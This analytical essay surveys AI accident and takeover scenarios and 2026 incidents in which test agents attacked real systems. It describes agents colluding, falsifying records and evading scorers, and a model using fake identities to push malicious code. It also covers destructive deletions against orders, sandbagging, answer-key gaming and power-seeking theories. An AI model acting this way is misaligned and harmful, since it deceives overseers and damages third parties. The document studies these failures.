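In a Royal Society lecture in February 2026, Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist who advised GO-Science on its 2026 scenarios, made the most prominent recent prediction of an AI accident. According to RNZ's *Oxford professor's AI disaster warning* (2026), he expects a major disaster because companies are under intense commercial pressure to release AI products. His examples include a deadly software update for self-driving cars and an AI-driven breach of airline systems. He thinks such an event could permanently damage public trust in AI.

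The airline example is not a pure case of erratic failure, because it involves a break-in. If criminals used AI to get into an airline's computers and ground its planes, the AI might work exactly as they wished. Even if the AI went further than its users intended, somebody or something would still have chosen the airline as a target, whereas the car update example requires no attacker.

Wooldridge blames the way AI learns from probabilities, which makes its answers swing between highly accurate and completely made up. Hertford College's *Professor Michael Wooldridge delivers Faraday Prize Lecture at Royal Society* (2026) reports that he contrasted language models, which work mainly by matching patterns in enormous amounts of data, with traditional programs that compute exact answers to well-defined problems. He said language models are often inconsistent and are bad at revising their beliefs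 given new information. This is a good reason to expect trouble from a chatbot or an AI agent, but it explains the car disaster less well, because every vehicle makes the same mistake. Commercial pressure is a better explanation there, since a company in a hurry may test an update on too few streets.

The fear about public trust has some precedent. GO-Science noted in 2023 that public hostility to genetically modified crops in the 1990s was one reason Britain uses them less than other countries do. That happened without any disaster on the scale Wooldridge has in mind. It is harder to say whether a single accident could turn people against a technology as varied as AI, because people who stopped trusting driverless cars might well go on using AI at work.

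### The market meltdown

Thomas writes that many people who fear an AI disaster think the most likely one is a crash in which AI trading systems, trained on the same data, react to an ambiguous headline by selling at the same moment. People see prices falling and sell too, and trillions of dollars are lost before mid-morning. In April 2025 the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* gave a more cautious version, warning that firms using advanced AI might take increasingly similar positions and behave alike under stress, which would amplify a shock. A year later the Bank said it was testing for this kind of herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

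*Agentic Trading* (2026) describes how the crash could happen. Developers build trading agents on the same few language models and train them further on similar financial texts, so the agents tend to favour the same investments. When the price drops, many of them reach the point at which they are set to sell, and their sales push the price down further. This makes the market more dangerous than the taxi fleet, because each sale lowers the price that every other agent responds to, while one taxi's false stop does not make another brake across town.

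Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, discussed AI agents in finance in her June speech *Agents of change* (2026). According to The Next Web's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026), she worries that agents could cause a meltdown by all responding to the same signal in the same way, even if none of them behaves irrationally. Euronext quotes her as saying that having a person check everything an agent does is probably unrealistic. The Bank is considering switches that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

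Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, tested the scenario in a simulated market. They gave three language models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google, a single holding of shares to manage. All three sold the entire holding after one fake headline. The models did the same after reading a real hoax press release from 2000, which had cut the value of the company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. Wang and Saxena then filled the market with hundreds of agents that made decisions as these models had. With 400 agents, one fake headline crashed the market in every run, because each agent sold everything in one order and all the orders arrived together. The trading pause that American exchanges use for large price swings did not start in any of the 300 headline runs.

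That crash is partly a case of misuse, because somebody has to write a fake headline. In another test, which needed no attacker, Wang and Saxena simulated a fall about the size of the 2010 flash crash. Adding 400 agents whose model sold when prices fell increased the drop from 9.2% to 17.3%.

How alike the agents are matters more than how many there are. Wang and Saxena cite a study in which ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were worth only about 1.4 independent ones. If the errors of every pair of forecasters have the same correlation *ρ*, then *n* forecasters are worth this many independent ones:

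effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

With *n* at 10 and an effective number of 1.4, *ρ* is about 0.68. At that correlation, even a thousand forecasters would be equivalent to fewer than 1.5 independent ones. A market with thousands of AI traders could therefore contain little more than one independent opinion. Wang and Saxena also mention a simulation in which more capable models acted more alike, so better models might make this problem worse.

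But agents that act alike can also make a market work better. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes a simulated market with traders who bought and sold at random, a dealer who set prices, and agents from one of three model families. As AI agents replaced the random traders, the price stayed closer to the asset's true value. Random traders are an easy standard to beat, but the result makes sense, because agents that all recognise a bargain will push its price up to where it should be. The effect seems to depend on whether the information the agents share is true, since a fake headline sends them all in the wrong direction.

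It is also unclear how strongly AI agents herd. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of the research, mentions Federal Reserve experiments in which AI agents copied one another less than human participants did and relied mostly on their own information. This is less reassuring about correlated failure than about imitation, because two agents built on the same model can make the same mistake without observing each other. The survey found no study that had measured herding among AI agents in live trading. The meltdown is therefore plausible and supported by simulations, but nobody yet knows how close real markets are to it.

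### Deaths, money and trust

A country would survive nearly all of these accidents. In Arnold and Toner's deadliest civilian scenarios, hundreds of people die. In one, an autopilot overrides the pilots after an instrument fault and flies an airliner into a hotel. In another, a skin cancer app trained mainly on data from northern Europe misses tumours on dark skin for several years. The chip factory scenario and a series of blackouts mostly cost money. The market crash that Thomas describes costs much more, though prices recovered quickly in the 2010 flash crash. Wooldridge thinks much of the damage would be to AI's reputation.

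The harm in these stories has fairly natural limits. A fleet has a fixed number of cars, a chlorine cloud disperses, and an exchange can close for the day. The faulty systems also don't try to stop anyone from switching them off (the autopilot resists its pilots, but only because its designers meant it to smooth out sudden control movements). Arnold and Toner wrote one story without such limits. An American missile defence system mistakes an unusual glare over the Bering Strait for a series of launches and fires interceptors. China's radar detects them, and Chinese commanders order a retaliatory strike. The story starts in peacetime, but its danger comes from the same weapons as in the flash wars.

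GO-Science's 2026 scenarios raise the possibility of a threat to human existence in Take-Off, where an AI with hidden goals might resort to extreme measures to keep or extend its power. None of these sources describes ordinary accidents adding up to the end of civilisation. The worst that GO-Science expects from an unreliable agent in Slow Burn is some missing emails and documents.

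## Scenarios that mix machine error with power-seeking or failing institutions

An ordinary accident could do lasting damage if something exploited the confusion, or if the people in charge could no longer fix the problem. Four scenarios published between 2019 and 2026 combine machine error with one or both of these conditions. All four include some erratic behaviour and some purposeful action. The purposeful action comes from AI systems in two of them and mostly from companies and governments in the other two.

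### A cascade with something waiting behind it

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano tries to replace the familiar picture of a malicious AI that surprises its creators. In the first part, society slowly loses control of its direction because AI is better at improving things that are easy to measure, such as the number of reported crimes, than what people really want. The second part ends in a sudden breakdown.

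Training searches through an enormous number of ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. Some of them might amount to a drive to gain influence. Christiano argues that a system with such a drive would score well, because good scores are a route to influence. Tests would not easily weed it out, because if developers favour systems that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best strategy for a system that seeks influence. He doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. One reason for hope, he says, is that training changes successful systems a little at a time, so it might produce systems that do roughly the right thing before any is sophisticated enough to profit from seeking influence.

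For a long time the influence-seekers are useful and look harmless. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company absconds with the money or a law enforcement system starts seizing resources to prevent its own shutdown. People repair these faults, and if they do this well, they may never see a medium-sized disaster that would make them rethink. Meanwhile they grow more dependent on automated systems, until they could not recover if many failed at once.

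A shock then occurs, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems face conditions unlike anything in their training and malfunction. Their failures worsen the disturbance, which pushes other systems further outside the conditions they were trained on, and frightened people make mistakes too. The mechanism resembles that of the 2010 flash crash.

At this point the influence-seekers change their behaviour. They gained by cooperating while institutions worked, but now they gain more by controlling what comes afterwards. Christiano considers this the main difference from a normal accident, because it leaves people with powerful systems that they probably cannot remove.

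The cascade is the erratic part of the story and causes most of the immediate destruction, but the lasting harm comes from the influence-seekers. If they weren't there, the survivors of even a terrible breakdown could start to rebuild. The influence-seekers might still win without a cascade, and Christiano describes a quieter ending in which military leaders give an order one day and find that nothing obeys it. The two parts are hard to separate in practice, because some of the apparent failures in the cascade could be deliberate acts by systems that are working perfectly, and the people caught up in it couldn't tell the difference.

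Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected in a comment on the essay that the most influential systems would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they ought to police one another. He added that the world could not easily recover if every national leader launched a coup on the same day, but that this does not make such a day likely. Wei Dai, another commenter, replied that something similar had happened in China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power without much coordination. Ngo later lowered his estimate of the scenario because the essay never specifies what the automated systems are doing when they "go off the rails" or what makes one shock recoverable and another not. That criticism seems right, since whether the world could recover from the cascade depends on which systems it hits, such as advertising software or the water supply.

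The essay also misled some readers about how violent its ending is. Carl Shulman complained in the comments that a Vox article had missed the robot armies, and Christiano agreed that they were an important part of the second story.

Armies may be the slowest institutions to become this dependent. Jake Steckler was a company commander responsible for about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones and other equipment. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026), Steckler writes that AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even if they had controlled the whole internet and the power grid. The US Defense Department still used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. This is a good argument against the cascade happening early in the military, but it is weaker for banks or power companies, which replace their software much faster.

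### Racing companies and a powder keg

*Catastrophe through Chaos* (Marius Hobbhahn, 2025) describes a scenario in which most of the AI works fairly well. Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for scheming. He used to expect something like Christiano's story, but with earlier and more prominent scheming. He now thinks that a catastrophe, if one happens, will probably have no single clear cause.

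In Hobbhahn's scenario, an AI can replace a top researcher at an AI company by 2027, and a year later the companies run between 10,000 and a million automated researchers. Developers can get their models to behave acceptably nearly all the time, but they cannot guarantee it. The models still occasionally make things up and sometimes pursue slightly wrong goals. Monitoring systems catch many of the mistakes but miss others, which cause financial losses or deaths. The developers compare these failures to self-driving car accidents. Hobbhahn grants that the developers are right in a narrow sense, because the early systems do more good than harm, but the critics are worried about later systems.

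Minor scheming is routine too. Agents secretly try to switch off safeguards that get in the way of their work. They regularly try to deceive users and developers, but they either don't try to gain extreme power or get caught trying. When asked why they keep using such agents, the developers answer, "Yeah, they sometimes do that. But they are also really good at coding."

Some of this had happened by late 2026. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) collects "sparks of scheming" in current models. GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperformed on safety research. In a training exercise, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised that the published answer was wrong, suspected that the answer key would reward it anyway, and worked out that training would penalise an honest reply. In such cases it sometimes gave the answer it expected to score well. N8 Programs judges that the models' motives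 were mostly well-meaning and that the behaviour was too loosely organised to count as scheming. Hobbhahn expected people to tolerate about this level of misbehaviour.

The disorder in this scenario is in the institutions. At least three developers are within six months of one another, and each knows that the first to reach superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, will gain an enormous advantage. Politicians are afraid of overregulating their national champions, and the military worries more about a rival getting there first than about losing control. Nobody has a plan for the last step, from AI that can transform the economy to superintelligence, which takes between six months and three years.

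During that time, five dangers grow at once. Two states could go to war over AI. A single group could use AI to cause a pandemic. A company could become too powerful for any government to control, and a country could gain similar power over the rest of the world. An AI could also escape everyone's control.

If, for illustration, each of the five dangers independently had a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A government that eliminated one danger completely would only reduce that to 34%. The combination is hard to deal with because fixing any one of them does little to lower the total risk, which is one reason Hobbhahn calls his own scenario unsatisfying.

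In all five dangers, the decisive acts are purposeful rather than malfunctions, and they are mostly human. Only the last danger depends on a machine's own aims. Companies and governments race because each has an understandable reason to. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise list unsafe institutional incentives among the causes of dangerous AI behaviour. AI errors matter because people get used to them. A company that has released ten flawed models without disaster has less reason to hesitate over the eleventh.

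A commenter on *Catastrophe through Chaos* answered that such a slow transition would very probably include an AI failure with significant loss of life, and that this would change everything. The commenter thought dozens of deaths in one incident would be enough. Hobbhahn replied that even severe loss of life would seem small compared with the benefits AI was bringing by then. The commenter pointed to nuclear power, where French voters have accepted the risk of accidents and German and Italian voters have not. The comparison shows that an accident can turn one country against a technology while its neighbour continues to use it. In a race, a pause by one country might therefore give another the lead.

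### Mediocre machines in charge

The machines Hobbhahn describes are very capable, but in a 2025 short story, a villainous corporation called Vastum replaces experts with less capable AI.

Vastum's first product in the story is a chatbot architect. A developer named Thom describes the apartment building he wants, and the chatbot shows him a handsome model and makes whatever changes he asks for. The chatbot only fills in a form, and an ordinary program then assembles the building from a library of ready-made rooms. When Thom gets frustrated, underpaid workers in India secretly take over the conversation. The finished building has no boiler room, so the builders have to convert one of the apartments. The ventilation doesn't suit the climate, and the residents live with black mould. A human architect would have caught these faults and talked Thom out of his worst ideas, but the design was so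 cheap that he still makes a larger profit than usual.

Other industries follow. The economy has come to depend on investors' confidence in AI, so investors need it to replace workers. Companies dismiss the objections of doctors, scientists and engineers as self-interest. Vastum and its rivals own most of the media, and most politicians own shares in these companies. As experts disappear, there are fewer people to correct the machines' mistakes and less good work to train new machines on. After 90% of air traffic controllers lose their jobs, several planes crash. Blackouts and shortages become common.

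Most of these machines are mediocre rather than unreliable. A mediocre system is consistently worse than a competent professional, so most of its error is what Hägele and colleagues call bias, whereas most of an unreliable system's error is variance. A second developer who ordered a building from Vastum would probably get much the same damp rooms. Any architect could have predicted the damp, but Vastum has fired nearly all of its architects.

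Mediocrity is easier to fix, but only if someone can notice it, a weakness described in *Aligned to whom?* (Lopopolo, 2026). Ryan Lopopolo, an experienced software engineer, dislikes the code that models write by default, so he hesitates to trust them with accounting or law, where he could not spot the equivalent faults. He blames training in which non-experts rewarded work that an expert would have rejected. A fault introduced this way would appear for every customer, and most of them would never notice it.

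The story's ending does depend on unreliability. A Vastum employee in charge of military reform has AI rebuild the American nuclear warning system. The new system performs very well in over a million hours of simulation, and the government connects it to the launch system. A few months later it mistakes a cluster of escaped balloons for missiles and starts a nuclear war.

A million hours is about 114 years. If the system had raised no false alarms in that time, its makers could have been 95% confident only that the true rate was below about three per million hours, or one every 38 years. Even that limit would hold only if the real sky resembled the simulated one, and the simulations presumably didn't include the balloons.

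An erratic machine causes the worst single disaster in the story, after a long decline caused by mediocre ones. People are responsible for both, since they chose to put the machines in charge. None of the AI in the story wants anything. The story's author considers this scenario very unlikely, partly because the public already distrusts technology companies and would demand regulation. The premise is also dated, since the models of late 2026 are far better at programming and mathematics than Vastum's. But the author argues that the danger doesn't depend on a fixed level of ability and remains as long as people's confidence in AI grows faster than AI improves. A well-meaning machine might make it worse by encouraging people to relax.

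### A hopeless bid for power

A machine that is excellent at one thing and poor at another could be more dangerous than one that is mediocre at everything. Brad Taylor applies this idea to AI takeover in *Misguided power-seeking* (2026).

In the standard takeover story, the AI has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it is so far ahead that nobody could resist it. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher whom Taylor discusses, argues that the danger begins earlier. He calls power-seeking "easy" when the plan is highly likely to succeed if the AI attempts it. In other cases the AI might fail but could still think the attempt worth the risk. Both kinds are rational in the sense that the AI acts because it has at least a plausible chance of success. Taylor drops that assumption and describes misguided power-seeking, in which an AI competently carries out dangerous steps in a bid for power that has no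 plausible chance of success.

It requires two things. One is a tendency to seek power whether or not power would be useful. Taylor names two possible sources. The first is persona selection, the idea that a language model learns to imitate many characters from human writing and later training selects one for it to play. A model whose character was partly based on the rebellious computers of science fiction might grab control because such a character would. The second is reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Extra access and resources help with many tasks, so a model might learn to acquire them habitually, even when they serve no purpose.

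The other ingredient is uneven ability. Reinforcement learning works best on self-contained tasks whose results a computer can check, such as hacking into a server. A computer can't check whether controlling that server would bring an AI closer to running a country. A model could therefore become an expert hacker while remaining very poor at judging whether a hack would help it gain power.

Suppose that such a model plans to seize a country's electricity network and demand its own data centres in return. It has a 90% chance of getting into the network. It must then keep control while engineers disconnect the equipment by hand, and make the government honour the deal. The chance of doing both is one in a thousand, so the whole plan would work about once in 1,100 attempts. A rational schemer would wait for a better opportunity. But if the model believes that the second half has a 50% chance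 of working, it estimates a 45% chance for the whole plan and goes ahead. The attempt has a 90% chance of cutting off power, including to hospitals, and the model almost certainly gains nothing.

This is also why Taylor expects misguided power-seeking to create a window of vulnerability before the risks from rational power-seeking arrive. A misguided power-seeker acts as soon as it can carry out the first steps of a plan, while a rational one does little visible harm until it is strong enough to have a real chance, which may take years. How the window would end is less clear. A model that learned to judge plans properly would stop making hopeless bids for power, but if it still sought power, it might wait until it had a good chance of success.

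Steckler gives a reason to think present-day bids would be hopeless. He takes the AI break-ins of 2026 seriously but doubts that they lead to a military takeover. An AI would have to capture existing weapons, build its own, or persuade armies to stand down, and each route has so many obstacles that success is improbable. But these obstacles would deter an AI from trying only if it understood them, and Taylor's main point is that it might not. Steckler would probably not object, since he also argues that poorly controlled AI is a large-scale threat well short of takeover, especially in military hands.

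Misguided power-seeking is hard to place among the usual categories. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) separates misbehaviour, in which a model intentionally pursues goals contrary to its developer's, from a bug or a failure of capability. The electricity plan fits both categories. The paper also accepts a proven lack of capability as evidence against the risk of a given kind of misbehaviour. For a misguided model, that evidence would have to cover every dangerous step along the way. A test showing only that the model could not take over a country would not rule out the blackout.

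The bid is purposeful, so it is not strictly an erratic failure. Even the misjudgement could be consistent, with the model overrating the same sort of plan every time. The attack would look erratic to investigators because they would search for a sensible aim and not find one. The model's purpose and skill together cause the damage, while its bad judgement explains why the attack comes so soon and why it fails. The severity would depend on the target. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) calls its mildest category "deviation", which covers events that do some harm but are not severe or lasting enough to count as national emergencies. A crashed company server would belong there, but a nationwide blackout probably would not.

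There is some evidence about how common power-seeking is. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) proposes two tests. The first asks a model multiple-choice questions about power when it has no task to finish, to measure whether it chooses power for its own sake. The second gives it a task and measures whether it seeks power along the way. Taylor's argument is mainly about the first kind of power-seeking. *SysAdmin* (2026) covers the second. In its system-administration tasks, another language model flagged power-seeking 1.82% of the time. That was an overestimate, since 11 of the 51 flagged cases in a check turned out to be harmless. The behaviour was easy to detect when the researchers explicitly pointed the models towards such goals. Even at this low rate, cases would add up over many thousands of tasks.

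Taylor's argument may be weakest in assuming that the two skills develop separately. Breaking into a well-defended network takes planning, and a model that learns to abandon a dead end there might also learn to recognise a hopeless plan elsewhere. But a hacker gets quick feedback about dead ends, while nobody gets to practise taking over a country.

### Does most of the risk come from rare misbehaviour?

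A model that otherwise almost always behaves well might make a misguided bid for power. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, Rohan Subramani (2026) published a November 2026 discussion among several researchers about how much of the danger comes from such models. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster.

Subramani made three claims. The first, which he thought about 90% likely, is that current AIs try to strike a reasonable balance between what their developers and their users intend on the vast majority of requests they receive in practice. The second, which he thought about 80% likely if the first is true, is that this will remain true up to the early superintelligences. Together, these figures imply about a 72% chance that both claims are true. The third is that misalignment would still carry an existential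 risk above 10% even if nobody ever built any other kind of AI, because of what happens on the tiny minority of requests. Subramani believed the third claim too, but saw a 20% chance that he would change his mind within six months.

Some people who worry a great deal about AI support the first claim. Evan Hubinger (2025) wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current language models seemed "pretty well aligned", though he remained very worried about future ones.

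Owen Cotton-Barratt rejected the third claim. He thought that most of the risk comes from AIs that consistently have large-scale unintended goals, and that rare misbehaviour matters because it makes that outcome more likely. He guessed that it at most doubles the chance, but said he was not confident.

A multiplier of two would mean that rare misbehaviour accounts for half of the total risk. If it raised the risk from 5% to 7.5%, a multiplier of 1.5, it would account for a third. If it tripled the risk from 5% to 15%, it would account for two thirds. In general, its share is 1 − 1/*m*, where *m* is the multiplier. Cotton-Barratt and Subramani could therefore agree that rare misbehaviour is dangerous and disagree only about the size of *m*.

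Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who writes forecasts of AI progress, asked whether the first claim would be true of human slaves. A slave may do what the owner wants on nearly every occasion for decades and want to be free the whole time. An observer who counted good days would conclude that the slave shared the owner's aims. If AIs are in a similar position, good behaviour on the vast majority of requests is weak evidence about what they are trying to do, and the first claim deserves much less than 90%.

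The answer also depends on why the bad behaviour is rare. An AI that misbehaves at random would seldom do so when it could cause a permanent disaster, and its other copies would mostly be behaving well and could help to stop it. An AI that misbehaves only when it has a real chance of success would do so just as rarely, but at the worst possible times. A model that fails on some unusual trigger falls between these two cases, because many copies could fail together, like the taxis near the Springsteen buses.

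Rare misbehaviour could also do permanent harm indirectly, which is perhaps the best argument for a large multiplier. AI companies increasingly use their models to build the next ones. A model that sabotaged or botched one safety test in a thousand would look very well behaved, but a single failure could let through a successor that consistently pursues a hidden goal.

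## What the AI agent break-ins of 2026 resembled

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each disclosed that AI agents had attacked real organisations during tests of their hacking skills. The testers had meant the agents to attack only practice targets. Investigators have since searched for an explanation in the agents' long records of their actions and chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

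An erratic agent's errors should be hard to reproduce and should not consistently favor any one outcome. A reckless agent is likely to repeat much the same behavior whenever its task seems to require it. A scheming agent is likely to hide its aim from its supervisors, perhaps with help from other agents. Investigators can also ask the agent what it was doing, though it may not answer honestly.

### Deleted databases and mailboxes

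Some agents did damage without hacking anything. In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his live database after he had told it to make no more changes. The agent then told him, wrongly, that he could not recover the data. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to delete and to wait for her approval. It started deleting them and ignored her messages telling it to stop, so she ran to her computer and shut it down. The same arrangement had worked well on a small test mailbox. Yue said that the real mailbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation, and that it lost the instruction to wait when it did so.

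Neither agent had anything to gain from its deletion. Yue's case is close to a pure erratic failure, in which an agent that had earned some trust suddenly lost track of a rule. Lemkin's is harder to classify because the agent's false statement looks like a cover-up, but language models also make false statements when there is nothing to cover up. A single deletion can't show whether an agent would do it again.

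A deletion in one of the 2026 break-ins did recur. Anthropic had told Claude Opus 4.7 to break into a fictional company, but it found a real one with a similar name, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Four separate runs attacked the same company. In its reasoning, the model recognised that the business was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise. Hägele and colleagues use the term "bias" for mistakes that repeat in this way. This one was also fairly easy to correct. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead considerably less often.

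### Seven hundred agents and an imaginary check

The largest break-in happened at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. In early July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of secret data that proves the break-in worked. Some tasks were accidentally impossible because the specified weakness did not let anyone in.

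METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages in a shared software store. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

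Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, and they could have passed by submitting it. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the automatic scorer would also check their records to see whether they had found the flag in the intended way. They spent days trying to defeat this check, which, as METR understands it, OpenAI had never switched on. METR infers that they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and only secondarily to find answers, since many were already confident that their tasks had no answers.

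The agents were well organised. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and other agents passed the work on. "Recruiters" looked for agents that were nearly out of time and pressed them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own scores but teach the others something. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them soon joined in. At least one agent examined what the others were doing, judged it malicious and refused to take part.

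OpenAI puts more weight on the test conditions. In a July statement quoted by ITPro, the company attributed the incident to a combination of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, "all with reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes". In its later technical report, OpenAI wrote that the models had circumvented the controls meant to keep them off the internet. It listed remedies including better network security, chain-of-thought monitoring and changes to model training, so it seems to regard the incident as a failure of alignment as well as security.

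The break-ins resembled the accidents Perrow describes in many ways. The broken tasks gave agents a reason to cheat, the software store let them find one another, and a misreading of the rules kept them going. Each of these faults would probably have done little harm alone. But hundreds of agents pursued the same goal for days, and nearly all made the same choice when the attack began, so their conduct was not erratic. The break-ins were also a correlated failure, because agents built on a few models faced the same situation and responded alike.

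Much of the evidence counts against calling the attack an accident. METR found that the agents recognised it as unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway because they expected the research to be useful and tended to help their "peers". At least a fifth of the agents in METR's set of about 1,300 records showed clear interest in falsifying those records. About 7% succeeded in some places, though all the falsified entries METR found were small tests. The agents wanted the records to show an honest solution when there had been none.

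This technically meets the definition of scheming, because the agents deliberately pursued a goal their developers did not intend and tried to conceal it. But they were hiding it from a grading program. Whenever METR saw an agent explain why it wanted to falsify its record, the agent mentioned the scorer and not a human supervisor. The agents also wrote out their plans in chains of thought that investigators could read, and showed no interest in altering them. Their goal was a passing score on ExploitGym, which would have been useless after the test, and an AI seeking power over the world would have had little reason to pursue it.

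Some agents were willing to sacrifice their own scores, which is harder to explain as reckless task pursuit. An agent pursuing only its assigned task should not give it up to help an unfamiliar agent with a different one. METR suggests that the agents were inclined to be helpful, which is plausible because developers train models to help people. But this also means that a goal spread from one agent to others that had no need of it.

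METR's evidence has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI models to read most of the records, though they describe these models as often unreliable. They could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Their agreement also excluded the questions of how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done anything worse. OpenAI has said that agents were already using unsanctioned message boards during training in May, so the July episode was not isolated.

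### Mistaking the internet for a simulation

Anthropic's four incidents, all from the tests that were accidentally connected to the internet, involved one agent at a time. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records and later 481 million, and found seven runs in which Claude had broken into real systems. Its first disclosure, on 30 July, described these as closer to operational failures, because Claude had apparently believed that its targets were part of the exercise. In September the company withdrew that judgement, writing that it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed.

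The change was mainly due to Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package on a public site. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and Mythos 5 used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. It kept writing that it was in a simulation, though it could evidently recognise real systems when it wasn't attacking them. Anthropic later showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from this run one piece at a time, and they judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly said this following only about 1 in 100 of its actions.

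Anthropic also stopped the recorded run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Just after it had decided to publish the package, it acknowledged the possibility up to 88% of the time. By the time it published, it hardly ever acknowledged this. It was about twice as likely to admit possible harm when told that nobody would read the answer (27% compared with 13%). When it admitted some risk and Anthropic asked why it was carrying on, it usually took the admission back. It stopped or scaled down its plans only 7% of the time.

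Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies what it is already doing. The mistakes were also biased in the statistical sense, since they mostly favoured carrying on. A model that was merely confused ought to make mistakes in both directions, and sometimes stop an attack on a practice target because it mistook the target for a real one.

The model was also less likely to stop the longer it had been working. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were allowed. When the reminder was the last thing Mythos 5 read, it stopped at once 90% of the time. When three of the model's own turns came after the reminder, it stopped only 40% of the time. So the model could follow the rule, but its own recent activity quickly outweighed it. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely.

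Chance played a part in one of these incidents. An unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether its surroundings were real, wrongly decided that it was inside a copy of the entire internet, and broke into outside accounts. Then it realised its mistake and stopped. When Anthropic replayed the run from earlier points, the model continued its attack most of the time. An investigator's view of whether the model was safe might therefore have depended on which run they saw. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried to abandon its task and could not.

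Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in any of the four incidents, no attempt to hide evidence and no cooperation between agents. The incidents are therefore best described as reckless pursuit of a task, though Mythos 5 gave different answers in public and in private, which casts doubt on its honesty. Anthropic's tools for reading a model's internal activity gave weak evidence that Mythos 5 was less certain it was in a simulation than it claimed.

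### Fake identities at the AI Security Institute

AISI's tests produced the clearest case of deception. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI ran two hacking challenges 122 times with several models, deliberately leaving internet access on and switching off the developers' safeguards. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

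In the worst run, after permitted methods failed, Mythos 5 treated an unrelated software project as a way into its target and offered the project a change that contained malicious code. To get the change approved, it invented several people to persuade the maintainer, the volunteer who decides which changes to accept. When an outside developer warned that the code was dangerous, the model defended itself, writing in one reply, "I don't think your warning is fair" (Constantin, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, 2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model called the problem an honest mistake, pretended to fix it, and tried to put the malicious code back. The maintainer never accepted the change, and AISI found no sign that anyone was harmed. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe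 form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

*Deviant Machines* (2026) quotes further findings from AISI's first report. The model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. In other runs, agents left public messages offering to work with other agents. Some of AISI's instructions mistakenly ruled out the only route to a solution, which left the agents with an impossible task like those in ExploitGym. But some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions, so the errors don't fully explain the behavior.

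Mythos 5 must have invented the reviewers deliberately, because building a false identity takes many steps that all serve the same end. But it was deceiving the maintainer to finish the task AISI had given it, and it wrote this openly in its chain of thought. A schemer would have deceived AISI about its goal. The distinction matters for classification but would be little comfort to the maintainer, who had to deal with persistent and skilful deception either way.

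Mythos 5's behavior does look erratic in that it varied between runs, staying within bounds in 34 of 43. If each run had the same chance of going wrong, a tester who tried only five would have had about a 31% chance of seeing nothing unusual. Some of the variation may have had ordinary causes, since the runs covered two challenges and some of the instructions were faulty. The agents' goals were predictable, even though it was hard to predict whether an attack would happen.

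### What changed when the target was real

AISI then tested whether Mythos 5 had simply misunderstood who the maintainer was. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) went back to the moment just before the model submitted its malicious code. An agent on a long job regularly summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers added facts to the summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, then let the model continue in a simulation for up to 50 turns. They also asked it directly what it thought about attacking.

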